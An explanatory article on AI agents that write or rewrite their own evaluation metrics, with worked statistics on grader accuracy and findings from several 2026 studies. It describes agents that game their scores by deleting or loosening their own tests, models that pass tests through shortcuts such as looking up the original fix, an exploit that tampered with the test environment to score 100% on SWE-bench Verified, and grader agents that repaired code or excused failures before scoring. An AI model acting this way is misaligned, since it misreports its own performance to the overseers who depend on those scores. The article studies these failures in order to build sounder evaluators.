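# Agents that write their own evaluation metrics, and how those metrics diverge from human-written ones

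## What it means for an agent to write its own metric

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, reading files, running code, checking the results and acting again until it meets a stopping condition. Engineers now use such agents to make programs faster, write prompts that get better answers from a model, or improve a policy (the rules by which, say, a game-playing program picks its next move) or another model. The agent needs a score to tell whether a change helped or did harm. Sometimes a person has already written one, but often a model writes it, and in some systems that is the same model whose work the score will grade.

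### The loop

The agent proposes a change, and a scoring procedure grades the changed version. The loop keeps the change if the grade is good enough, which normally means better than the previous version's, and discards it otherwise. The agent then starts again from a surviving version. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) describes the same cycle as propose, accept or reject, and select, where selecting means picking which survivor to modify next. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes a fuller version, in which a candidate must also pass regression tests (checks that what used to work still works) and an evaluation on held-out examples, and the loop stores the traces of rejected candidates as counterexamples.

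The optimisation signal is the score that decides which changes survive. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, points out that "better" in such a loop means whatever some evaluator defines as better, so every loop amounts to a claim that a signal can replace human judgement. That claim is easy to defend when the signal can simply be computed. FunSearch, an early system of this kind, looked for programs that produce new mathematical constructions, which another program can check. AlphaEvolve, a later coding agent from Google, found faster routines for multiplying matrices, whose speeds a timer can compare.

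Scoring also requires examples. *Meta-Harness* (2026), which describes a system for optimising the code around a model, calls the examples used to score candidates during optimisation the search set; other papers call them the training or validation set. The test set consists of fresh examples that never influence the optimisation or the choice of the final candidate. The agent that proposes changes in Meta-Harness never sees test results. This separation matters because a loop that tries hundreds of versions will find some that do well on the search set by luck or by fitting its peculiarities. A team can easily lose the separation by scoring five finalists on the test set and shipping the best one, because the test results have then influenced the choice and the winning score is no longer unbiased.

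### Why a model writes the score

A verifier is a program or judge that returns pass or fail on one attempt at a task. In the self-improving systems that *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews, the verifier existed before the self-improvement loop started, as a benchmark's unit tests or a hand-written metric. Most tasks from real-world use have no verifier, and they cannot enter a loop until somebody writes one. *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) cites MCPMark, a benchmark of tasks in file systems, databases and similar environments, whose makers reported several hours of expert effort for each task and its verifier.

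Writing a metric is difficult partly because of the labour involved and partly because people leave some of what they want unstated. Someone who gives the instruction "sort the invoices in this folder by year" also wants every invoice kept with its contents unchanged, and the neighbouring folders left alone, but has written none of this down. The intended objective is what the people running the system want, whether or not anyone has turned it into a score. A generated metric is a scoring procedure that a model writes to try to capture that objective. It can be test code, a checking script, a rubric (a list of criteria with points), a judge prompt (the instructions under which a model grades outputs) or a reward function (a formula whose value guides training).

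Long runs are another reason to have agents write their own metrics. A program's tests have to grow with it, and *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) observes that a person cannot rewrite a complete specification after every edit. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the existence of a reliable metric as a hidden assumption behind every loop in which agents create and revise their own skills. For many tasks, therefore, such a loop is practical only with a generated metric.

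### Three degrees of authorship

A model can have more or less control over how it is scored, and the risk rises with that control. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) explains that when an agent's own model or past attempts supply the check, its reliability depends on how independent the verifier is of the policy being tested.

The least risky arrangement is for a separate model to write the metric once, before the run. In Veritas, a coding agent writes a verifier from the task statement and the initial state of the environment. It has no reference solution, and no attempt at the task exists yet, so it may misread the task but cannot shape the test around a particular solution. Li and colleagues use a similar arrangement, in which one role writes the evaluator and another improves the workflow. The evaluator stays fixed during each search and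 is revised only between searches.

Li and colleagues gave the roles separate jobs but ran all of them on Claude models, apart from one deliberately weaker executor. Chen and colleagues note that when the generator and the evaluator share weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), their biases correlate. Prompting the same model a second time therefore provides less independence than using a different model.

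Risk goes up when the optimising agent writes the metric itself, even if it never revises it. Suppose a user asks the agent to sort invoices by year, meaning the year on the invoice, and the agent takes this to mean the year someone last saved the file. It sorts the files that way and writes a test that checks the same date, so every file passes even though the folder is sorted incorrectly. No later round of the loop can expose the mistake, because the same misreading produced both the sorting and the test.

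Something close to this arrangement already exists as a product. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* announces a tool that helps people write evaluations for "skills", which are packages of instructions for its Claude models. The same tool also creates and improves the skills, according to the product page, Anthropic's *Skill Creator*. But a person stays involved, and can read a proposed evaluation and object to it, a protection that an unattended run lacks. Anthropic describes most people who write skills as subject experts who know their own workflows but lack the means to tell whether an edit helped.

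The riskiest arrangement lets the optimising agent rewrite the metric during the run. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the agent submits a new policy and new tests together in every round. From outside, this looks like normal software maintenance. Jiayi Weng's 2026 blog post *Learning Beyond Gradients* describes a coding agent that improves a program by reading failures, editing code, adding tests and watching replays. Adding a test after a failure is good practice, but an agent with permission to add tests can usually loosen or delete them too.

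Some researchers deliberately let the metric change but limit how it can change. *Who Grades the Grader?* requires the metric to keep agreeing with an anchor set, a small fixed set of trusted labels (ten items in that case). *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) improves together the agents and the evaluators that score them, but freezes each evaluator for part of the run. Such safeguards can make a changing metric safer than its place in the ordering suggests. The ordering ranks setups by how much opportunity for error they leave, and a careless separate model can still write a worse metric than a careful agent writes for itself.

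### A score whose yardstick moves

Programs gamed fixed scores long before agents could edit their own tests. Guo and colleagues argue that the newer problem is different because the verifier has become part of the system that evolves. Suppose an agent's program passes six of ten tests. If the tests are fixed, the agent can raise the score only by changing the program, either honestly or by a trick such as recognising the test inputs and returning stored answers. Anyone who discovers the trick can repair the tests and rescore every earlier version.

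If the agent can also edit the tests, it can delete the four that fail and report six out of six. The score rises from 60% to 100% even though the program hasn't changed. Scores from the third and eighth rounds also can't be compared, unless somebody saved both sets of tests and runs both programs on both sets.

Deleting failing tests is crude and easy to spot. Guo and colleagues list subtler ways to raise the score: using easier test examples, lowering thresholds, and concentrating tests on local cases unlike those the program will handle in use. An agent can do any of these without intending to cheat, merely by trying to make its tests pass. It therefore helps to distinguish the self-score, which an agent gets from tests that it wrote or maintains, from the deployment score, which is its performance on an evaluation that it can neither see nor change. Guo and colleagues measured a gap between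 the two in agents that edit their own tests.

Chen and colleagues organize their survey around a similar distinction between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, and open-ended self-improvement, which also modifies the criteria of improvement. Nearly all the papers they surveyed describe bounded self-refinement. An agent that writes its metric once and never changes it fits neither category, since its evaluator is fixed but not external.

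### A grader in numbers

Suppose a team wants a better prompt for drafting replies to customer complaints, and a model has written a grader that passes or fails each reply. Before trusting the grader, the team has people label 200 replies, and they label 120 good and 80 bad. These labels are the human reference for judging the generated metric. The grader then marks the same 200 replies.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
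|---|---|---|---|
| People say good | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| People say bad | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 138 | 62 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the grader passes, here 114 / 120 = 0.95. Specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails, here 56 / 80 = 0.70. This grader therefore rarely fails good outputs, but it passes three in ten bad ones.

The team's dashboard would show a pass rate of 138 / 200 = 0.69, while the true share of good replies is 120 / 200 = 0.60. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the link between the two numbers, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it in a readable form:

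reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

With the team's figures, this is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.57 + 0.12 = 0.69. The first term is the share of all replies that are good and pass, and the second is the share that are bad and pass.

Lee and colleagues show that the grader's error changes sign at a true rate of (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which here is 0.30 / 0.35, or about 0.86. The grader overstates true rates below that point and understates those above it, so it would report a true rate of 0.90 as 0.885. It also shrinks differences. If a better prompt raised the share of good replies from 60% to 70%, the reported rate would rise from 0.69 to 0.755, a gain of only six and a half points. These figures hold only while sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and a loop that changes the replies can change both.

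Raw agreement is the share of replies on which the grader and the people give the same verdict: (114 + 56) / 200 = 0.85. That sounds good, but some of it would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept its own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. The grader passes 0.69 of the replies and the people pass 0.60, so both would say "pass" on 0.69 × 0.60 = 0.414 of them and "fail" on 0.31 × 0.40 = 0.124, for a chance agreement of 0.538. The observed agreement is 0.85, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.538) / (1 − 0.538) = 0.312 / 0.462, or about 0.68, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. A grader that passed all 200 replies would agree with the people on 60% of them but have a kappa of 0.

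Kappa alone is still not enough to choose a grader for a loop. A grader with the errors swapped would fail 24 good replies and pass only 6 bad ones. Its raw agreement would still be 0.85 and its kappa almost unchanged at about 0.70, but its sensitivity would be 0.80, its specificity 0.925, and its reported pass rate 0.51. In a loop, the swapped grader would err mostly by rejecting good changes, while the team's actual grader would err mostly by accepting bad ones, which later rounds would then build on.

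### Goodhart's law, and the limits of the human yardstick

*Embedded Agency* (2019) cites the British economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose longer answers tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long. Length is then a fair guide to quality until someone selects answers for length and gets longer answers that are no better, as in an illustration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). How badly a measure fails depends on its errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error and finds the effect very weak when the errors follow a normal distribution. When extreme errors are common enough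 relative to extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal correlate negatively among the top scorers, so raising the score there makes things worse. For the team with the complaint replies, the risk lies in the 24 bad replies that pass. If such replies are easier to produce than good ones, a loop that selects on the grader's verdict will produce more of them.

The law applies to human-written metrics too, since a person's test suite is also only a stand-in for the intended objective. SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks models to fix real bugs in software projects, uses those projects' own tests. According to the *Veritas* paper by Zhang and colleagues, 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks, flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions, and discarded 68.3% in all. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from the remainder, and a year later 26 of them still had tests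 that accepted wrong patches. One exploit scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks without solving a single task. The benchmarks' designers had accidentally let the official tests run in an environment that the agent or its patch could change, and the verifier accepted whatever results those tests produced.

A loop's disappointing score can have several causes, including a data gap and a metric gap. The data gap is the difference between one metric's value on the search set and its value on the test set. The metric gap is the difference between the generated metric and the human reference on the same examples. In the complaint example, the metric gap is 0.69 − 0.60 = 0.09 before any optimisation. This calculation assumes that the 200 human labels are correct. Lee and colleagues explicitly make the same assumption in their derivation, supposing that the people agree or that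 a fixed procedure has settled their disagreements.

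## Writing the evaluator and the defects to expect

The form of a generated metric determines what it can observe, and so which mistakes it is likely to make. Five forms are common.

| Form | What it observes | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| String or regex check (a search for words or text patterns) | The characters in an output or file | Passes the right words with the wrong meaning, and fails correct paraphrases |
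| Unit tests | How code behaves on the inputs in the tests | Miss behaviour that no test covers, or demand details that the task left open |
| Check on the final state | Files, settings or database records after the attempt | Misses what the agent said and how it got there |
| Rubric | Whatever its user reads, one criterion at a time | Omits requirements, or rewards an item for looking finished |
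| Judge prompt | Any text or images that fit in the prompt | Gives different verdicts on the same input, and favours long or plausible work |

### What each form misses

String checks are easy to write but also easy to satisfy by accident. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated evaluator for a trip-planning agent that counted matches against 30 action verbs. The sentence "the museum was closed" scored the same as a detailed plan for a visit. Official verifiers released with benchmarks contain such checks too. Zhang and colleagues audited six benchmarks for their *Veritas* paper and found a survival-analysis task whose evaluator searched the submitted script for five patterns. A single line of code that never runs could satisfy all five, and the evaluator passed a solution that had random numbers in place of the survival times.

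Unit tests run the code, which makes them harder to satisfy by accident. The pipeline in *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) turns merged code changes from GitHub into training tasks, and accepts a set of tests only if it fails on the buggy repository and passes on the repaired one. Tests that meet this condition can distinguish one wrong version from one right version, but they may still check something other than what the instruction asks for. Some tests in the collection checked functions unrelated to the task, and others required the output to include a typo from the original fix. The Qwen team built an agent to find such mismatches and compared its judgments with human annotations. Its best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 81 out of 100 for judging whether tests matched the instruction, compared with 91 to 95 for judging whether the instruction was clear. Tasks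 that a model never solved also included far more faulty ones than tasks it usually solved, so a pass rate of zero may be due more to faulty tests than to the model's limitations.

Tests that run on a finished repository can't show how the agent arrived at its patch. On three variants of SWE-bench, an average of 28.57% of attempts by the Qwen team's unmonitored model passed the tests but triggered a monitor for shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix. After training with penalties for those shortcuts, the figure was 0.56%, and passes without a flagged shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. But the same monitor supplied both the penalties and the measurement, so an attempt that passed by using a shortcut the monitor doesn't recognise would be counted as free of shortcuts.

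A check on the final state looks at what the attempt changed. *OpenComputer* (2026), which builds tasks for agents that operate computer software, compared hard-coded checks with a model judge on 120 finished attempts that people had also graded. The hard-coded checks matched the human verdict on 113 attempts, and the model judge matched it on 95. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, where the checks agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%, but errors on items add up over a task. If a task had three items and the errors were independent, a judge with 92.2% accuracy per item would get all three right only 78% of the time.

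State checks are of little use when the correct outcome is no change. Zhang and colleagues examined 146 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations with a simulated customer and a database. In 24 of those tasks, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, and an agent that did nothing received full marks on 23 of the 24.

Rubrics and judge prompts can cover qualities that no test captures, such as whether a web page looks right. The Qwen team had models grade 671 web-development tasks from source code and screenshots, using checklists of about 26 items per task. The resulting ranking of eight models was close to the human one, with a Spearman correlation of 0.81 to 0.905 (1 means the same order), but the graders agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of 15,698 individual comparisons. Ties may explain some of the disagreement, but a loop has to choose between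 individual versions, so a good ranking of eight models is weak evidence that a rubric can guide the loop. Training against judges that relied on code and screenshots also taught models to write longer and longer code, because length raised the score. A judge that operated the page in a live browser, clicking buttons and filling in forms, avoided this and led to higher test scores.

Judge prompts can also be unstable. MCP-Atlas, one of the benchmarks in the *Veritas* audit, uses a single model judge for all 500 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues gave the judge identical input twice at temperature zero, it changed its verdict on 72 tasks. It rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. The judge's instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, but it failed values 4% off on 100 tasks and passed values 6% off on 40.

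*The Verification Horizon* compares tests, model judges and human review on three qualities: scalability (whether the signal is practical to use at the scale of training), faithfulness (how much of what the user wants it reflects) and robustness (whether it holds up when a model optimises against it). It credits each method with two of the three. Tests cover only a small part of what people want, model judges can be exploited, and expert review can't scale. The scheme helps show what a scalable grader gives up, but it is coarse. The paper rates unit tests as relatively robust, even though its own unmonitored model used shortcuts to pass them in more than a quarter of its attempts. And in *OpenComputer* the model judge, supposedly the more faithful option, agreed with people less often than the hard-coded checks did.

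A judge can also be an agent that can run the work it grades. The Qwen team gave such an agent a specification and a whole generated repository, and told it to draw up a checklist, verify each item and give an overall score. They compared its scores with those from the original project's tests, on 104 tasks with up to four solutions each. The agent often read the code without running it. When it did run tests, they covered single functions, so a repository that couldn't start might still score well. Sometimes it repaired the code before grading it, ran the tests already in the repository, or argued that a failure was acceptable.

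Revising the prompt raised the share of tasks on which the agent picked the best solution from 57.9% with the first version to 67.4% with the fourth. A fifth version added long lists of forbidden commands and more procedural rules, and the share fell to 59.6%. The average loss from picking a worse solution hardly changed between the first version and the fourth (0.086 and 0.089 on the tests' scale), so the agent made fewer mistakes with the fourth version, but they were larger on average.

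### What a coding assistant writes when asked for an evaluation

In those experiments, people had already decided how to score the work. Zhou and colleagues left that decision to the model as well. They took 20 existing agents, from a hotel-search assistant to a medical document processor, and asked a coding assistant to design and program an evaluation for each. Each agent came with a generic request, in effect "evaluate this agent", and a specific one. They compared EvalAgent, the system they propose, with four baselines that differed in what the model received and how it worked. EvalAgent adds written instructions on how to evaluate, code templates and current documentation for the software libraries involved.

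The paper's success measure, Eval@1, is the share of generated evaluations that run on the first attempt and produce a meaningful result. An evaluation fails if it gives the same score whatever the agent does, runs on invented data, or treats the agent's own predictions as the correct answers. The table shows results for evaluations written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The counts of keyword matching and lines of code come from the generic requests, while Eval@1 covers both kinds of request.

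| Method | Evaluators with keyword matching | Mean lines of code | Eval@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no tools | 12 of 20 | 694 | 17.5% |
| Assistant with source code only | 12 of 20 | 1,068 | 60% |
| Assistant with source code and execution traces | 7 of 20 | 844 | 35% |
| The same, but planning first | 15 of 20 | 1,902 | 30% |
| EvalAgent | 4 of 20 | 289 | 65% |

Keyword matching appeared in 35% to 75% of the baselines' evaluators, against 20% of EvalAgent's. The four EvalAgent evaluators that used it also included a model judge, whereas some baseline evaluators relied on keywords alone. The baselines wrote 2.4 to 6.6 times as much code as EvalAgent, and much of it did nothing. For 11 of the 20 agents, the planning baseline produced report generators that were never called.

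A good plan did not guarantee a good evaluator. For a career-advice agent, the planning baseline wrote a 1,031-line plan that included a review by subject experts on a scale from 1 to 5, but the code only checked whether certain keywords were present. Anyone who approved the evaluation based on the plan would have approved one that was never built. With Sonnet, the paper's model judge usually preferred the evaluations written without a plan.

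Eval@1 also misses some problems. The source-only baseline reached 60% partly because its evaluations ran on stubs (stand-ins for the real program) and so avoided the difficult work of reading traces. The planning baseline's code rarely crashed because it caught errors so broadly, but it often misread the trace format and reported zero for every metric.

EvalAgent's lead over the baselines was much smaller when the task called for fewer metrics. With a single metric, EvalAgent succeeded 60% of the time and the two baselines in that comparison 50% and 55%. With five metrics, EvalAgent reached 65% and the baselines only 30% and 40%. Without access to current library documentation, EvalAgent's success rate fell from 65% to 20% because the model wrote calls in formats that the libraries no longer accepted.

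Three experts compared EvalAgent's output with the planning baseline's and preferred EvalAgent's in 79.5% of their judgements. However, their scoring guide favoured concise code and plans, which gave EvalAgent an advantage because it was built to be concise. The study supports the claim that guidance makes evaluators simpler and more likely to run, although about a third of EvalAgent's evaluations still needed debugging. It doesn't show how accurate the evaluators are, because nobody compared their scores with human grades of the 20 agents' work. The study also used only Claude models.

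### How Veritas writes a verifier

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing generated verifiers with official ones. They study the harness, the program that gives a model files and tools and runs its commands, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI. Veritas makes three additions to an existing harness, OpenCode.

The writer cannot see reference solutions, official tests or labels, because the code that generates verifiers never loads the code that scores them. It sees the task statement, the initial environment and a contract that specifies what file to produce and what inputs the verifier will receive. The writer can still easily misjudge what evidence will be available, because it works in one environment and the verifier runs later in another. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the verifier receives the files an agent left behind but none of the commands it ran.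 On τ²-bench, it receives the conversation and the before and after states of the database. The writer on τ²-bench also gets the task author's note on what the task is meant to test, which a task from everyday use may not have.

The evidence header, the first of the additions, deals with this problem. It lists the verifier's inputs and tells the writer to check only what those inputs can show. If comparing the environment before and after can show whether a requirement was met, that comparison takes precedence over the conversation, because an agent can write that it cancelled a booking without doing so. If none of the inputs can show whether the agent met a requirement, the writer must leave it unchecked and say so. One banking task required the agent to verify a customer's identity. Plain OpenCode's verifier accepted a conversation in which the customer gave her date of birth, even though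 the database contained no record of a verification. The Veritas verifier looked for the record and rejected the attempt.

A library of 19,603 rules for finance, law, airlines and banking supplies requirements that a task leaves unstated. The agent writing the evaluator searches it like a folder of files and uses only the rules that apply. On an airline task, plain Claude Code found that no basic-economy booking in the database had a bag, concluded that the free allowance was zero and rejected a correct booking with one bag. With the additions, it found a rule that tied the allowance to membership status, worked out that this customer was entitled to one bag, and accepted the booking. However, the 77 airline rules come from other tasks in τ²-bench, and 698 banking entries are the titles of the benchmark's own policy documents. A team in a new field would have to assemble an equally relevant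 library to expect the same help.

The authoring principles are nine short rules for writing the verifier program. The verifier should judge results rather than implementation details, fail an attempt that does nothing or merely claims success, and pass correct work in an unfamiliar form. Each check should use the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong. The writer must always deliver a file and confirm that it loads. Zhang and colleagues found two of the rules, the loosest comparison and the final loading check, through a 32-round improvement loop that tested edits to Veritas against official labels.

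After the verifier is ready, a probe runs it. If the verifier crashes or accepts something known to be wrong, such as the environment before any work has been done, the harness gets one chance to rewrite it. The new version replaces the old one only if it passes the probe. The probe is weaker on τ²-bench, where it confirms only that the file exists and loads. All the harnesses in the comparison had the same probe, so the probe can't explain Veritas's advantage over the others.

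### How well the verifiers agreed with official verdicts

Official verdicts can be wrong, so Zhang and colleagues first filtered the tasks. They kept a task only if its official verifier accepted the reference solution and rejected at least one other attempt. They resolved by hand any verdict that differed from the one the attempt should have received. On two of the benchmarks, they also removed tasks whose verdicts changed between repeated runs.

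Their measure, κ*, is Cohen's kappa except that it counts a missing verdict as wrong, whether the verifier crashed or never existed. Suppose a benchmark has 50 good and 50 bad attempts, and a verifier judges 40 of each and gets 36 of each right. On the 80 attempts it judged, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. Counting the 20 missing verdicts as errors reduces observed agreement to 72 out of 100, so κ* is (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44.

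The change can reorder the harnesses. On Terminal-Bench, a harness called pi had the best kappa on the attempts its verifiers judged, 0.671, but 67 of the 189 attempts got no verdict and its κ* was 0.048. For a loop, missing verifiers and wrong verdicts are worth reporting separately, because a team will soon notice a missing verifier but can't tell a wrong verdict from a correct one by looking at it.

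The next table gives κ* for seven plain harnesses and Veritas, all running GLM-5.2. Plain OpenCode, one of the seven, has its own column because Veritas is built on it.

| Benchmark | Range for plain harnesses | Plain OpenCode | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (58 tasks) | 0.164 to 0.726 | 0.563 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified (138 tasks) | 0.396 to 0.693 | 0.678 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench (33 tasks) | −0.043 to 0.387 | 0.336 | 0.465 |
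| TB-Science, scientific computing (39 tasks) | −0.201 to 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.548 |

With the same model, changing only the harness moved κ* on τ²-bench from 0.16 to 0.73. Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, but some of its leads are small. On τ²-bench it beat plain Claude Code by 0.061, while two runs of plain Claude Code differed by 0.083. Its gain of 0.224 over plain OpenCode is much larger than the difference between those runs. The Terminal-Bench and TB-Science results are stronger evidence because Zhang and colleagues chose those benchmarks after designing the three additions. On two further benchmarks, where the verifier picks the better of two responses that the writer has already read, most harnesses scored near the maximum and Veritas had no clear lead.

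Adding the same instructions to Codex CLI and Claude Code improved five of eight results. Claude Code gained most on Terminal-Bench, rising from 0.238 to 0.586, largely because it began to deliver verifiers it had previously failed to produce. On τ²-bench, where it was already strong, it fell from 0.726 to 0.688.

Removing Veritas's additions one at a time had different effects on the two benchmarks. On τ²-bench, κ* fell from 0.787 to 0.726 without the evidence header, to 0.472 without the domain rules and to 0.250 without the authoring principles. With only the header and the rules, the model wrote more checks and rejected more correct attempts, which left κ* far below plain OpenCode's 0.563. On SWE-bench Verified, removing the header did the most harm, mainly because missing verdicts rose from 15 to 46. Agreement on the attempts that did get a verdict changed little.

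Zhang and colleagues also tried three other models, comparing Veritas with the model vendor's own harness each time. Veritas did better on all four benchmarks with Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, however, Codex CLI scored higher on SWE-bench Verified (0.720 against 0.692), Terminal-Bench (0.311 against 0.277) and TB-Science (0.540 against 0.423). On τ²-bench, the model delivered no verifiers for the 47 banking tasks under Veritas and two under Codex CLI, too few for a comparison. The GPT-5.6 Sol results could mean that this model gains little from the added instructions, or that it works better in its own vendor's harness. Running Codex CLI on GPT-5.6 Sol with and without the added instructions would separate the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues tested the instructions in Codex CLI only with GLM-5.2.

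Most configurations ran only once, and most of the attempts were artificial: reference solutions, empty runs, and solutions with a piece removed or a number changed. Real agents fail in less obvious ways. The generated verifiers have also never guided an improvement loop, where attempts would adapt to them. The results show how well the verifiers sort a fixed set of mostly simple attempts, but a verifier that does this well could still fail under optimisation.

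### Too strict and too lenient

Generated verifiers in these experiments rejected most correct solutions. On Terminal-Bench, those from Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, and those from plain harnesses accepted 30% to 42%. They were much better at rejecting bad work. The Veritas verifiers failed 97% of untouched environments and 89% of the cut or corrupted solutions that the official tests also rejected. In the terms of the complaint-reply example, they had high specificity and low sensitivity. Missing verdicts count as errors here, but they explain little of Veritas's low acceptance rate because only 7 of its 189 attempts lacked one.

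This is probably because the writer has to describe a correct result without having seen one. In a task about proteins, an agent had to predict which positions in six sequences carry an unnamed feature, and only one answer was correct. Qwen Code's verifier fitted a rule to the training examples and accepted only the answer that rule gave. Gemini CLI's verifier contained a guessed answer. Both answers were wrong, so both verifiers rejected the correct solution. The Veritas verifiers checked the format and whether each position held the right type of amino acid. They accepted the correct solution but would also accept a wrong list of positions that met those conditions, though no wrong attempt in the test set did.

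Official verifiers more often passed bad work. On 33 of the 146 τ²-bench tasks, the official verifier rejected an agent that took no action, but accepted at least one attempt with a skipped step or a slightly wrong value. In DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with hand-written checks, the checks for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference patch after one block of changes was removed. For a third benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, one model read the evaluators' source code and reported suspected defects, and a second model tried to refute them. Of the 158 suspected defects that survived, 91 made the evaluator too lenient and 29 made it too strict. One evaluator compared five totals in a set of transactions but didn't check which customers the transactions belonged to, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to an unknown customer.

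The methods partly explain the contrast. Removing part of a correct patch can show that a verifier is too lenient but not that it is too strict, and on the benchmarks used for the comparison, tasks were dropped if the official verifier rejected the reference solution. Agents' Last Exam is better evidence because the search there covered both kinds of error. The developers who screened SWE-bench found that official tests can also be too strict.

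Generated graders can also be lenient. The evaluator agents in *The Verification Horizon* gave inflated scores when they read plausible code without running it or excused its failures. A script tends to be strict when it fixes an expected answer in advance, while a grader that judges by appearance tends to be lenient. In a loop, strictness is usually safer than leniency, unless the verifier requires a wrong answer, because the loop can then succeed only by producing that answer.

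### A worked case: finding damage in a plate

In one of the TB-Science tasks, an agent must write a program that locates damage in a plate. Twelve sensors sit in a ring on the plate. Each in turn sends an ultrasonic wave that the others record, giving 12 × 11 = 132 signals. Damage mostly changes the signals that pass near it. The agent gets one set of recordings from a healthy plate and no example of a damaged one. The official test runs the program on seven hidden recordings of damaged plates and allows an error of 2 cm. The task comes with a placeholder program that always returns the centre of the plate.

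Plain OpenCode's verifier ran the program on the healthy recordings and checked that it returned one point inside the plate. A healthy plate has no damage to find, so any point inside it met the check, and the placeholder passed. The probe is meant to catch this, but a harness gets only one repair and keeps its original verifier if the repaired version fails the probe. Verifiers from two other plain harnesses also accepted the placeholder.

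The Veritas verifier simulated damage by altering recordings from a healthy plate. It chose a point, took every signal whose path ran within 2 cm of it, and added to each signal a weak, slightly delayed copy of itself, so that the recordings resembled those of a plate damaged at that point. It did this for three points and allowed an error of 3 cm at each. The placeholder always returns (20, 20), the center of the 40 cm square plate. It failed because the first simulated damage was at (16, 16), which is √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 cm away. The reference solution found all three points and passed.

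The writer did not need the answers to the hidden recordings because it could build a problem with a known answer. Its test is still easier than the official one because it tolerates a larger error and uses a single plate, while the official recordings come from other plates and sensor layouts. A program that worked only on the example plate could pass this test and fail the official one. The comparison included only two wrong attempts, the placeholder and an empty file, so it does not show how often this would happen.

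### An order of work for writing a verifier

A team that wants a model to write a verifier can take the work in this order.

1. List what the verifier will receive when it runs: the final files, the database before and after, the conversation, or only the output. The writer should have this list before it explores anything.
2. Write down the requirements, including those that the task leaves unstated, such as company policy or files that must stay untouched. Mark as unchecked any requirement that the listed evidence can't show.
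3. Choose a form for each requirement. Compare states where the result leaves a record, run the program where behaviour matters, and use a judge prompt for qualities that someone has to read or look at. Keep string checks for cases where the exact string is itself the requirement.
4. Where the correct answer is unknown, build inputs with known answers, as in the plate example, or check properties that any correct answer must have. Don't let the model guess the answer and then demand it.
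5. Loosen each comparison until it would accept a correct solution in a different form, but no further than the point where it would accept a wrong one.
6. Keep the number of metrics small, and compare the finished code with the plan line by line. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a careful criterion may have turned into a keyword search on the way.
7. Run the verifier on the untouched starting environment, which must fail unless the task really requires no change. Then try an attempt with one step missing.
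8. Have a person supply at least one correct attempt, preferably two that differ in form, and confirm that they pass. The Veritas probe has no such step, because no correct attempt exists when its verifier is written, and so it can't detect the rejection of good work that was the verifiers' most common error.
9. Record crashes and missing verdicts separately from failures, and save the version of the verifier that produced each score.

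## Checking a generated grader against human judgements

Checking that a verifier fails an untouched environment and passes a known solution is only a first test. In a loop, it will also have to grade outputs that nobody planned for, and a team can find out how it handles those only by having people judge some of them too. The team with the complaint replies collected 200 human labels and calculated a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. How far the team can rely on those figures depends on which replies it chose, how people labelled them and how many there were.

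### Choosing and labelling the outputs

The sample should cover the whole range of scores, because a grader that can tell excellent work from nonsense may still fail to separate the middling versions that a loop has to choose among. With a pass/fail grader, this means labelling outputs the grader failed as well as those it passed, since labelling only the passes would miss any good output that the grader rejected.

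Sampling by score distorts the error rates, however. Suppose the team had labelled 100 passes and 100 fails instead of 200 random replies. In the earlier table, people called 114 of the 138 passes good (83%) and 6 of the 62 fails good (10%). At those rates, the new sample would contain 83 good passes, 17 bad passes, 10 good fails and 90 bad fails. Sensitivity would be 83 / 93 = 0.89 and specificity 90 / 107 = 0.84. Both are wrong for a stream of replies in which 69% pass. Weighting each pass by 0.69 / 0.50 = 1.38 and each fail by 0.31 / 0.50 = 0.62 recovers the random sample's values of 0.95 and 0.70.

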